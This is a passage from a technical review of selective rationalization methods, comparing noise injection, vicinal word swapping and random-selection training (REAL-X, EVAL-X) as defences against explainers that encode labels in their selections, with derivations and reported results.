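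Storek and colleagues do not explain why the stretches became longer. They may have done so because noise makes any single word unreliable, so selecting several words from the same phrase gives the predictor a better chance of receiving the phrase's meaning. That would be a useful side effect, because their system does not penalize fragmented rationales.

The reading also turned up a typical mistake, in which the model trained with noise sometimes left "film" out of the phrase "the film is cast perfectly", although the annotators had marked it. "Film" is so common in film reviews that its TF-IDF score is low and the noise often replaces it. The explainer then learns to avoid the word even where it belongs in the explanation. Storek and colleagues suggest basing the replacement probabilities on knowledge of the task, but leave this for future work. They also expect problems in languages such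 as Czech, where a word has many forms and counting each form separately would make the word look rarer than it is.

### Whether a stronger explainer benefits more

If the explainer does harm by learning the predictor's quirks, an explainer that can learn more should do more harm, and noise should help it more. Storek and colleagues tested this on their new film-review data set. In one version, training could change all the weights of the explainer's BERT. In the other, those weights stayed frozen at their pretrained values, so the explainer could not learn a task-specific representation of the text. The table shows rationale F1, again averaged over five seeds.

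| Explainer's BERT weights | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| Frozen | 30.0 | 30.5 |

The explainer with trainable weights chose worse rationales than the frozen one without noise, but better ones with it. Noise added 5.7 points when the weights were trainable and only 0.5 when they were frozen. This fits the argument's prediction and is the best evidence for it in the 2023 study. The result also matters in practice, because freezing the explainer is itself a simple defence, yet the trainable explainer with noise scored 3.3 points higher than the frozen one without it. There is still a lot of room for improvement, since a perfect explainer would score about 64 if annotators mark about 9% of a review and the explainer selects 20%.

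The two rows may differ for reasons unrelated to codes. The second predictor uses the explainer's BERT, so freezing those weights limits that predictor too. The frozen version also trained on batches of 64 examples for up to 10 passes through the data, while the other used batches of 16 for up to five. These differences matter less for comparisons within a row, where the main change is the noise.

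There is also a rival explanation for why BERT makes a poor explainer. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with GRUs, a much smaller kind of network, on the beer-aroma reviews. In the plain select-then-predict model, rationale F1 was 41.8 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. Replacing the GRU with BERT lowered F1 by 10.7 to 14.5 points in three more elaborate systems. But a three-layer GRU did better than a one-layer GRU in all four systems, so extra capacity was not harmful in itself.

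Yuan and Yu blame the way BERT represents text. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word's representation, and by the last layer these representations are so similar that the explainer has difficulty distinguishing evidence from filler. It may then select filler early in training, and a powerful predictor learns to predict the correct label anyway. To measure this, they looked for reviews where the model predicted the correct label but its selection overlapped little with the human rationale and consisted largely of punctuation, articles, pronouns and similar words. Under their strictest definition, at least half of the selection had to be such words, and 12.4% of the test reviews qualified when the plain model used BERT.

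Noise injection could help here too, because it replaces these words most often. This makes them less useful to the predictor, whether the explainer selected them as a code or because it could not distinguish them from evidence. The capacity test is therefore stronger evidence that noise helps a BERT explainer than that the explainer had learned the predictor's quirks. However, Yuan and Yu's explanation does not obviously account for the trained explainer doing worse than the frozen one, so both explanations may be partly right.

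### Credit for words the explainer did not choose

Liu and colleagues argue that noise injection is fundamentally flawed because it gives the explainer the wrong feedback. The predictor scores the altered rationale, but training adjusts the explainer's original selection. If a substitute happens to produce a good prediction, training rewards the explainer for selecting the word the substitute replaced.

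A one-word rationale shows how noise could reinforce a poor selection. Suppose the explainer selects "the" from a positive review. The word carries no information, so the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the noise replaces "the" with "delightful", the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11. If the explainer learns directly from this loss, the update makes it more likely to select "the" next time, although "delightful" was never in the review. So the objection is correct about individual training steps.

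The effect over many steps is different, because the noise picks substitutes without regard to the label. "Dreadful" could just as easily have replaced "the". The predictor would then give "positive" a probability of 0.1, and the loss would be 2.30. If the two substitutes are equally likely, the average loss is 1.20, which is well above the 0.69 for leaving "the" in place. The same holds for any pair of substitutes that push the prediction equally far in opposite directions. If one gives the correct label a probability of $q$ and the other $1-q$, then

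$$\tfrac12\big[-\ln q-\ln(1-q)\big]\;\ge\;\ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

with equality only when $q$ is 0.5. The loss punishes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident correct answer. On average, then, balanced noise discourages the explainer from selecting "the", which is what Storek and colleagues want. The misplaced credit remains as extra randomness in training.

The answer is weaker if most substitutes favour the same label. Suppose that 80% of them look positive to the predictor, as "delightful" does, and 20% look negative. The average loss for selecting "the" is then 0.54 in positive reviews and 1.86 in negative ones. An unaltered "the" has a loss of 0.69, so the explainer would be wrongly rewarded for selecting it in positive reviews and heavily penalized in negative ones. It could learn to select filler mainly from positive reviews, a new code created by the defence. This is less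 likely because the method rarely draws keywords as substitutes and the predictor trains on the same noisy rationales. A random "delightful" also appears in negative reviews during training, so the predictor should learn to give such words less weight.

A second answer depends on the design of the system. In the example, the explainer learned directly from the loss of the predictor that received the noisy rationale. In A2R, Yu and colleagues stopped that predictor's gradient from reaching the explainer because it was too unstable. The explainer learns mainly from the second predictor, which receives the real text, so the noise can influence the explainer only through the term that penalizes disagreement between the two predictors. Storek and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1, and the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so the term adds at most about 0.07 to the explainer's loss. A lucky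 substitute can pull the second predictor's output slightly toward the right label, but it does not directly reward the selection of "the".

This answer complicates Storek and colleagues' own argument that the explainer abandons a code because the predictor stops responding to it. If little of that response reaches the explainer, it is harder to see how the explainer learned the code from the predictor or why noise made it abandon the code. The improvement must have come through the small disagreement term or less directly. For example, Storek and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, and noise may have changed which version that was.

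A simple experiment could separate these possibilities by replacing the chosen words with blanks instead of random words. A blank would still interrupt a code, but it would add no new word for the explainer to get credit for. If blanks worked better than random words, the objection would be right that misplaced credit is a real drawback. If they worked equally well, misplaced credit would probably not matter much.

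The objection applies most directly to the plain two-part model, where the explainer learns from the predictor's loss. Liu and colleagues used that model in their own tests of noise injection. In a separate set of single-seed tests, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports a higher rationale F1 for noise injection than for the plain model in seven of 12 comparisons. Noise injection had a lower F1 in the other five, including all three on beer palate.

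## The case for swapping selected words for others in the text

Liu and colleagues reject noise injection partly because they disagree with Storek and colleagues about what goes wrong in joint training. Storek and colleagues want to stop the explainer from learning the predictor's quirks. Liu and colleagues think the main problem is that the predictor trains on too narrow a range of rationales. It then makes poor predictions from better rationales, so training doesn't reward the explainer for choosing them. Their defence, vicinal perturbation, widens the range by swapping some of the selected words for unselected words from the same text during training.

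### Two sources of loss

The explainer learns whether a rationale is good from the predictor's cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues split this loss into two parts. Suppose the explainer selects the same rationale $z$ from many texts. Let $p(y)$ be the share of those texts that have the label $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the predictor gives to $y$ when it receives $z$. The average loss over these texts is

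$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)\;=\;-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)\;+\;\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same quantity, $\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. Averaging over all rationales gives the paper's equation:

$$H_c(Y,\hat Y\mid Z)\;=\;H(Y\mid Z)\;+\;D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y\mid Z)\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label, $\hat Y$ the predicted one and $Z$ the rationale. $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. It is zero if the rationale determines the label and, with two equally common labels, about 0.69 if the rationale carries no information about the label. Even a perfect predictor cannot reduce the loss below this term. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match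 and positive otherwise.

In theory, the explainer should look for rationales with the lowest conditional entropy, because those carry the most information about the label. But it learns only from the sum of the two terms, so a good rationale that the predictor handles badly can lose to a worse one that it handles well. For example:

| Rationale | Texts that are positive | Predictor's probability of "positive" | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | KL divergence | Loss |
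|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unfamiliar to the predictor | 90% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| B, familiar to the predictor | 80% | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rationale A is better evidence, but B has the lower loss, so training favours B. The predictor is then trained further on B and not at all on A. Yu and colleagues call this trap interlocking. Here, the quality of the evidence and the predictor's familiarity with it are written as separate terms.

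Liu and colleagues call the entropy term "model-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on the predictor, but it does depend on the explainer. A punctuation code can determine the label completely, which makes the entropy zero. Once the predictor has learned the code, the divergence is zero too. The accidental correlations described in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* have a similar effect. If the share of selected full stops that come from positive reviews grows from 60% to 90%, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The full stop then seems more informative, although its meaning hasn't changed. The equation therefore explains why training might miss a good rationale, but it doesn't distinguish a good rationale from a code.

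### How the selections narrow

At the start of training, the explainer selects words almost at random, and the predictor is about equally bad at using all of them. The divergence is then similar for every rationale, so the explainer should move toward those with lower entropy. According to Liu and colleagues, it does this too quickly, and once it finds some fairly good rationales, it raises their probability so much that it hardly tries others.

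To measure this, they trained the plain model on the beer-appearance reviews, selecting about 20% of the words. They took a batch of texts and compared the mask $m^{(1)}$ from one version of the explainer with the mask $m^{(2)}$ from the version one training iteration later:

$$\text{non-overlap}=\frac{\lVert m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}\rVert_1}{\lVert m^{(1)}\rVert_1+\lVert m^{(2)}\rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the number of positions where the masks differ, and the denominator is the total number of words selected in the two masks. The result is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no words in common. After about 100 passes through the data, the result had fallen to about 4%. In a text of 256 words, the longest the model accepts, a mask that selects 20% of the words selects about 51, so roughly two of them change from one iteration to the next. In a beer review of average length, about one changes.

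An explainer that had found the best rationales would stop changing, so a small change between neighbouring iterations is not a fault in itself. The other curves from the same run are more worrying. At this stage, overlap with human rationales had stopped improving, and training accuracy kept rising quickly while validation accuracy was flat, so what the predictor was still learning did not help it with new reviews.

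Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, reach a similar diagnosis by treating the explainer and predictor as players in a game. They argue that if the predictor misjudges the rationales, the explainer's gradient can shrink to zero while it is still selecting poor ones, leaving no training signal to change its selections.

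### Testing the predictor on human rationales

If the predictor was trained on too narrow a range of rationales, it should do badly on good ones that the explainer never selects. Liu and colleagues tested this on the three sets of hotel reviews. They trained the plain model as usual, froze both networks, and gave the predictor the explainer's rationales and human annotators' rationales from the test reviews. The predictor was sometimes much less accurate on the human rationales.

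The independent evaluator described earlier tests the explainer's rationales on a model the explainer was not trained with. This test instead gives the predictor rationales from a source it was not trained with. Poor results in either test suggest that the explainer and predictor work well only with each other, which is a sign of co-adaptation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor must be at fault because they take it as clear that the human rationales have lower entropy, but this is less certain than they suggest. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found across a variety of datasets and models that human rationales do not necessarily score well on automatic measures. Length could matter too. On average, annotators marked less of a hotel review than the roughly 15% that the explainer selected in Liu and colleagues' main experiments.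 If the explainer selected a similar amount here, its rationales had room for extra evidence, and the human ones were shorter than anything the predictor had trained on.

In a related study with the same lead author, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a predictor could label the explainer's selections accurately and still fail on the full review. Missing information cannot explain the failure, because the full review contains all the evidence. They also trained five versions of the plain model on the hotel-service reviews with different settings. Versions whose predictors did better on full reviews tended to have better rationales. This pattern fits the idea that a narrowly trained predictor misleads the explainer, though five models are few and a full review is much longer than the predictor's usual input.

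### How vicinal perturbation works

"Vicinal" means neighbouring, and the method trains the predictor on rationales that differ from the explainer's choice by a few words. The swap rate $p$ controls how many. Each time a text comes up in training, the program does the following:

1. The explainer produces its mask $m$ as usual.
2. For each selected word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It drops the word if the number is $p$ or less.
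3. It counts the dropped words. Call this number $k$.
4. It draws a random number for each word that the explainer did not select, and adds the $k$ words with the highest numbers.
5. The predictor receives the words in the new mask $m'$ and predicts the label.

In symbols, with $\varepsilon$ for the random numbers,

$$m'_i=\mathbf 1(\varepsilon_i>p)\ \text{ if } m_i=1,\qquad m'_j=\mathbf 1(\varepsilon_j\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest})\ \text{ if } m_j=0,$$

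where $\mathbf 1$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

Suppose the explainer selects 15 words from a 100-word text and the swap rate is 0.3. On average, the program swaps 4.5 selected words for unselected ones, so the predictor still receives 15 words. In the beer review from the start, the explainer selected "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A single swap might remove "very" and add "thought", leaving "thought a pleasant ruby red-amber color". It could equally remove "ruby" and add "delicious", which praises the taste and is no evidence about the look.

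The program makes only one altered version of a text at a time. The predictor's inputs still vary because each batch contains many texts and every pass uses new random draws. After training, the swapping stops and the predictor receives only what the explainer selected, so the guarantee about unselected words still holds for the finished model. The method adds no network. Liu and colleagues settled on it after they tried and failed to train the predictor on entirely random selections.

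The predictor will almost never receive the exact rationale that the explainer is missing. Suppose the best rationale differs from the current one by two of its 15 words. A swap has about a one in four million chance of dropping those two, keeping the other 13 and picking the right two replacements from 85 candidates. But each unselected word has about a 5% chance of being swapped in on each pass, so over 100 passes through that text it appears in the predictor's input about five times. If the method works as intended, it must be because the predictor learns about individual words and can then assess new combinations of them.

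### Where the substitutes come from

Noise injection takes substitutes from the vocabulary of the whole collection, so most of them do not occur in the text being explained. If it puts "delightful" into the rationale for a review that doesn't contain the word, the explainer cannot select that word later, even if it improved the prediction. Vicinal perturbation takes substitutes from the text itself, so the explainer can select a word next time if swapping it in improves the prediction.

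Swapping words does not fully answer Liu and colleagues' objection to noise injection, that the explainer gets credit for words it did not choose. The predictor still scores an altered rationale after a swap. Whether the credit goes to the new word or to the explainer's original selection depends on how the program passes gradients through the swap, and the published formula doesn't specify this.

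Swapping should disrupt a simple code better than noise injection does. In reviews of 100 words with ten full stops each, an explainer could signal the label by selecting 15 words that include one full stop if the review is positive and none if it is negative. If noise injection replaces the full stop 30% of the time, the predictor misses the signal in 30% of positive reviews. It makes almost no mistakes on negative ones, because a substitute from a vocabulary of thousands of words is rarely a full stop. If the two labels are equally common, the predictor is still right about 85% of the time.

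With a swap rate of 0.3, the selected full stop also drops out 30% of the time, but some unselected ones are swapped in. At least one full stop reaches the predictor in about 82% of positive reviews and 42% of negative ones, so the code gives the correct label only about 70% of the time. The false signals in negative reviews show the predictor the same meaningless mark under both labels, which is necessary for it to unlearn an accidental correlation.

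An explainer could get around this by selecting several copies of the same token. If it selected five full stops from each positive review, about four would reach the predictor on average, compared with about half of one from each negative review. Swapping also moves some of the selected positions, so it disturbs codes in the shape of the mask, which noise injection does not.

The disadvantage of swapping is that it does not protect important words. A swap is as likely to remove "ruby" as "a", whereas noise injection in principle spares the most distinctive words in a text.

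### The head-to-head results

Liu and colleagues compared the two defences on six sets of reviews. The table gives the average rationale F1 over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data set | No defence | Noise injection | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 66.8 (1.7) | 72.0 (1.5) |
| Beer: aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 68.8 (5.6) | 70.0 (3.1) |
| Beer: palate | 51.2 (4.0) | 53.3 (4.9) | 59.9 (4.7) |
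| Hotel: location | 52.6 (1.9) | 52.5 (1.9) | 56.1 (0.4) |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 (1.4) | 46.3 (1.4) | 48.0 (0.6) |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 35.7 (0.6) | 38.3 (0.7) |

Swapping has the highest score on all six. It beats the undefended model by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.8 for noise injection, which makes no real difference on the hotel reviews. Swapping's lead over noise injection is clearest on appearance, location and cleanliness, where it is large compared with the variation between seeds. The 1.2-point difference on aroma could easily be chance.

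This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers who ran it invented one of the methods, but they did take steps to make it fair. They tuned the general settings on the undefended model and used them for both defences. They also tried three replacement levels for noise injection and kept 0.1, which was best on most of the data. For swapping, they used 0.3 throughout, although a higher rate worked better on some of the beer reviews.

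The choice of model probably gave swapping a bigger advantage over noise injection than the tuning did. Both networks were small GRUs in the plain two-part system, whereas Storek and colleagues designed noise injection for a BERT explainer. In their tests, noise helped far less when they froze that explainer's weights, so a small explainer may have less to gain from it.

BERT models provide some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues used BERT for both networks on MultiRC and FEVER and copied the noise-injection scores from the 2023 paper. Swapping scored 24.1 to noise injection's 23.8 on MultiRC and 40.4 to 39.5 on FEVER, effectively a tie. The underlying systems also differed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the defence. On beer appearance with BERT, swapping scored 47.2 and the plain model 25.2, but the standard deviation for swapping was 7.9 and the test did not include noise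 injection.

The baseline is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 61.5 for the undefended model on the same beer-palate data, which is higher than the 59.9 that Liu and colleagues report for swapping. Their model selected 13% of the text rather than 15%, and a shorter selection makes a high score easier to reach on this data, but that explains only part of the ten-point gap between the two undefended models. On hotel service, Zhao and colleagues report the lower undefended score, 33.5 against 46.8 from Liu and colleagues, again with different amounts of selected text. Differences in set-up can evidently affect scores more than the defence does. Zhao and colleagues did not test either defence, so their results don't show which is better.

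Swapping also improves the predictor's handling of human rationales, the weakness that motivated it. Liu and colleagues trained one model with swapping and one without, then gave the human rationales to both predictors. The predictor trained with swapping was more accurate and had a lower loss. Before swapping was introduced, predictors sometimes did worse on human rationales than on their own explainer's selections. Liu and colleagues did not make that comparison for the predictor trained with swapping, so swapping reduces the bias against human rationales but may not remove it.

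### Whether the best rationale is near a good one

Vicinal perturbation explores only rationales close to the one the explainer already selects, meaning those that differ from it by a few words, wherever those words are in the text. Liu and colleagues justify this with the conjecture that if the explainer has found a fairly good rationale, the best one is probably close to it.

The first reason offered is that the predictor is not yet biased toward particular rationales at the start of training, so the explainer should already tend to select the most informative ones. The second is that, in practice, the plain model selects relatively good rationales in most cases. The first reason is weak because it concerns how informative two rationales are, not how many words they share. Two sentences in different parts of a review can be equally good evidence and have no words in common.

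The second reason is better supported. In the beer-appearance test, annotators had also marked 75% of the words that the undefended explainer selected. They marked more text than the explainer selected, so replacing the other 25% could have made every selected word a marked one. On the other five data sets, about a sixth to a third of the selected words needed replacing, after allowing for cases where annotators marked less text than the explainer selected. These rough averages are close to the 30% of words that the method swaps.

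An average can hide the difference between reviews where the explainer is nearly right and reviews where it is completely wrong. The conjecture fails for the reviews where it is completely wrong. A rationale that is a code made of punctuation has low entropy but may share no words with the real evidence. The same is true of praise for a beer's taste, which the explainer may select to predict the rating for its look because the two ratings tend to go together.

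The two-sentence example from Yu and colleagues is another difficult case. Suppose sentences A and B have 15 words each in a text of 100, and the explainer always selects B although A is better. At a swap rate of 0.3, an average pass brings in fewer than one word of A and keeps ten or eleven words of B. The predictor would learn A's words slowly and out of context, and B would usually still be enough for a prediction. Swapping might eventually lead the explainer to select A, but Liu and colleagues do not report a test that starts with the explainer fixed on the worse choice. Yu and colleagues' experiment with a skewed predictor would be such a test. Zhao and colleagues report results on it for five systems, none of which uses swapping or noise injection.

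Even when the explainer is close to the best rationale, moving toward it may barely lower the loss. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, illustrate this with a comment saying that the food is very delicious and the writer likes it very much. Either half is enough to predict a positive label. If the predictor gives that label a probability of 0.95 from one half and 0.99 from both, adding the second half lowers the loss by only 0.04, compared with 0.64 for finding the first half from a starting probability of 0.5.

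Swapping may help here for a reason unrelated to the conjecture. When the program can replace any selected word, relying on one piece of evidence is risky. At a swap rate of 0.3, a single telling word survives only 70% of the time, but at least one of two such words survives 91% of the time. Training should therefore push the explainer more towards selecting both halves of the comment. That would raise rationale F1 even if the predictor learned nothing useful from the replacement words.

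## The case for training the predictor on random selections

When training swaps some of the selected words, the explainer still chooses most of what the predictor receives. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) remove this influence completely by training the predictor on random selections that are independent of the input. The predictor never trains on the explainer's selections, so it cannot learn the explainer's code. The method worked well on images, but the one published attempt on beer reviews failed.

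### A label carried by a single feature

The argument applies to any input with separate features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Jethani and colleagues first prove how few features a code needs in ordinary joint training. Suppose an input has $D$ features and belongs to one of $K$ classes, with $K\le D$. Suppose also that the input fully determines the label and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Then, at the optimum, the explainer selects at most one feature.

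The proof counts masks. The number of masks that select at most $n$ features is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}.$$

An explainer that has inferred the label needs only $K$ different masks, one for each class, and the $D+1$ masks available with $n=1$ are enough. The predictor learns which mask stands for which class and is always right. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

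In a model that classifies handwritten digits, the explainer could encode the digit by selecting a single pixel. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 masks with at most one selected pixel, and the code needs only ten of them. The explainer could select the first pixel of the top row for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. Those pixels are almost always blank, but the predictor can infer the digit from the selected pixel's position. For a review that is either positive or negative, the explainer could select the first word for one label and nothing for the other.

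Real labels are rarely certain, so a second lemma lets each mask stand for a set of probabilities. A review of 145 words has 10,586 masks with at most two selected words, so the explainer's choice of mask could encode a 73% probability that the review is positive, rather than only the label "positive".

These results describe the best possible solution, which training may never reach. The single-feature result also depends on a penalty that grows with every word selected. Many text systems instead penalize any departure from a target share, such as 15% of the review. An explainer in such a system would have to select other words along with its code, but it would have far more masks to choose from.

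### The two objectives

The method is called REAL-X. In the notation used earlier, with $f_\omega$ for the predictor and $g_\theta$ for the explainer, its two objectives are

$$\text{predictor: }\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_\omega(r\odot x),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=1\text{ with probability }\tfrac12,$$

$$\text{explainer: }\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim g_\theta(x)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_\omega(m\odot x),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_t m_t\Big].$$

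To train the predictor, the program flips a coin for each feature to decide whether to show it, and flips again each time the example comes up. A special value replaces the hidden features, so the predictor can tell a hidden pixel from a black one. The explainer trains on the predictor's loss for its own mask $m$, which lets it adapt to the predictor. This step updates only the explainer's parameters $\theta$, so the predictor cannot adapt in return.

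Because the random mask $r$ is independent of the input, knowing which features are visible does not help to predict the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for every possible selection, the predictor minimises its loss by predicting the true probability of the label given the values of the visible features. Suppose every review contains full stops. Random selection shows the predictor full stops from positive and negative reviews equally often. It therefore learns to predict a probability of 0.5 from a lone full stop, and the explainer gains nothing by selecting one.

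In principle, training the predictor on random selections also prevents interlocking. The predictor is trained on all parts of the text equally, so it does not become good at using one sentence just because the explainer happened to select it first.

EVAL-X, a test based on the same objective, trains a separate model on random selections and uses it as an independent evaluator. If the evaluator does much worse than the explainer's own predictor on the same selections, the predictor was probably relying on a code. A model trained on the explainer's selections would not work as the evaluator, because it could learn the code too.

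Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator, EVAL-X, on artificial data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X scored the explainers slightly lower than these models did, by at most about 0.03 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. This check is infeasible for a beer review, which has far too many possible selections.

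### Digits, artificial data and X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with two existing methods that train both parts jointly, L2X and INVASE. They also built a control, BASE-X, which trains jointly but otherwise uses REAL-X's penalty and its way of estimating gradients. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model with the full image. The digit results were:

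| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 97.8% | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X selected one pixel per image. Its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time, but the evaluator, EVAL-X, did little better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. This result is very close to the optimum the lemma describes. BASE-X encoded some digits in its selections, choosing few or no pixels for a 1 or a 7. BASE-X and REAL-X differ mainly in how the predictor is trained, so the 30-point gap between them under EVAL-X is good evidence that random selections help.

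REAL-X still lost 7.1 points when the evaluator replaced its own predictor, although both had trained on random selections. Every trained predictor makes some errors, and the explainer probably learned to exploit those of the predictor it trained with. Training the predictor on random selections prevents the two networks from jointly learning a code, but the explainer can still adapt to the predictor.

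The artificial data tested a different weakness of joint training. One of the 11 features determined which of two formulas produced the label, and each formula used other features. A medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can select the right image and leave out the troponin result, because a jointly trained predictor can infer the result from which image was selected.

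REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time on all three artificial data sets. The joint methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. REAL-X also found at least 93.5% of all the relevant features, while no joint method found more than 86.3%. Its accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than that of the best joint method. However, up to 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE and BASE-X.

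The last test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then viewed the four methods' selections in random order for each of 50 test images and ranked them by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 (1 is best), ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Only two radiologists took part, but they ranked REAL-X first almost every time.

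None of these tests used text.

### A code that the predictor never learns

Even a predictor trained on random selections can reward an explainer for hiding something. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define a selection as encoding if knowing that the explainer chose those features adds information about the label beyond what the features' values give. Their example has three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 1, and $b$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 0.

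Suppose the explainer may select only one flip. A predictor trained on random selections doesn't know $c$ when it receives $a$ alone, so it gives a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches. The explainer's options then have these average losses:

| What the explainer selects | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always $c$ | 0.69 |
| Always $a$ | 0.61 |
| $a$ when $c$ is 1, otherwise $b$ | 0.44 |

The last option is chosen, although it hides the flip that determined the choice. The predictor has not learned the code, since it still assigns a probability of 0.7 when the label matches 90% of the time. But a reader would wrongly conclude that $c$ was irrelevant.

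Puli and colleagues found this behaviour when they limited REAL-X to a single selection. On artificial data, it left out the deciding feature for at least 80% of the inputs. On pictures made of four patches, where the colour of one patch decided which of two animal photographs mattered, it selected the right photograph and left out the colour every time. (They saw a similar omission when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to pick the important words in short artificial reviews.)

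The limit on selection length causes the problem here. If the explainer could select $c$ together with the relevant flip, the loss would fall to 0.33. In the 2021 tests, REAL-X had no fixed limit and always included the deciding feature. Text systems usually select only 10% to 20% of the words, so they are at risk when the evidence and its context do not fit within that share.

### The failed trial on beer reviews

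Liu and colleagues trained the predictor on the beer-appearance reviews for 300 passes through the data, showing it a random 12.5% of the words in each review and drawing new words at every iteration. They then froze the predictor and trained the explainer in the usual way for another 300 passes. They chose 12.5% because the finished explainer then selected about 15% of each test review, the same share as in their main experiments.

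They expected this predictor to evaluate any selection fairly, but they report that the model did not work at all. They attribute this to a low signal-to-noise ratio. By their figure, only 18.4% of the words in these reviews are relevant to appearance, so about four in five randomly selected words are noise. They turned to vicinal perturbation as a compromise.

The proportion of relevant words alone can't be the reason, because it is the same in a full review, and a classifier given the full text reached 87.6% accuracy on beer appearance in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Random selection reduces the amount of evidence. A review of 145 words has about 27 relevant ones, and a random 12.5% leaves the predictor with about three of them, scattered among 15 irrelevant ones.

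### Why the results differ

Neither group compared the two set-ups directly, so any explanation for their different results is an inference. The order of training is probably not a reason, because when Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor first and the explainer afterwards, the scores on their artificial data changed by at most 0.004.

A more likely reason is how much each predictor received. REAL-X shows half of the features, which in the beer review would leave about 13 relevant words instead of three. The difference is larger for phrases, because all their words have to survive together:

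| What the predictor needs to see | Half of the words kept | 12.5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| One particular word | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Two particular words, such as "not attractive" | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Three particular words | 1 in 8 | 1 in 512 |

If each word has a 12.5% chance of being selected, a predictor that receives "attractive" from the phrase "not attractive" also receives "not" only one time in eight. The rest of the time, it trains on a positive word with a negative label.

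Hiding features also does less harm in images than in text. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a digit is usually still recognizable with half of its pixels hidden, whereas the words around a hidden "not" don't reveal that it was there. Pixels also stay in the same place from one image to the next, while a reviewer can mention a beer's colour anywhere in a review. Redundancy cannot explain everything, because REAL-X also worked on artificial data whose 11 features were independent of each other. The small number of features probably helped. In some of that data, the label depended on just three features at a time, and a random half of the features includes all three in one case out of eight.

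Once the predictor had failed to learn, the second stage of Liu and colleagues' trial was unlikely to work. A frozen predictor that outputs about the same probability whatever words are selected has almost the same loss for every selection, so the loss provides little signal for training the explainer. In ordinary joint training, the predictor can at least improve as the explainer selects better words.

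Keeping half of the words might not solve the problem either. Coin flips on a 145-word review nearly always leave between 55 and 90 words visible, while a 15% rationale has about 22. In theory the predictor learns the right probabilities for every possible selection, but in practice it would almost never train on one as short as the rationales it is later given. Liu and colleagues kept 12.5% of the words, which avoided this mismatch but gave the predictor very weak evidence.

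### Random selections on other texts

One way around this dilemma is to vary how much of the text the predictor receives. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on 16 text data sets. They hid a random share of each text, from none to all of it, in half of every training batch, and left the other half intact so that the model would still work on full texts. About one in ten of the altered texts would then keep between 10% and 20% of its words, and others would keep enough for the model to learn from whole phrases.

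They wanted to test importance scores for a finished classifier, so they did not train an explainer. A model's output on unfamiliar inputs is hard to trust, so they used a statistical test to check whether texts with their supposedly important words hidden were unusual inputs for the model. Methods that find important words by hiding them were also consistently more faithful with this model.

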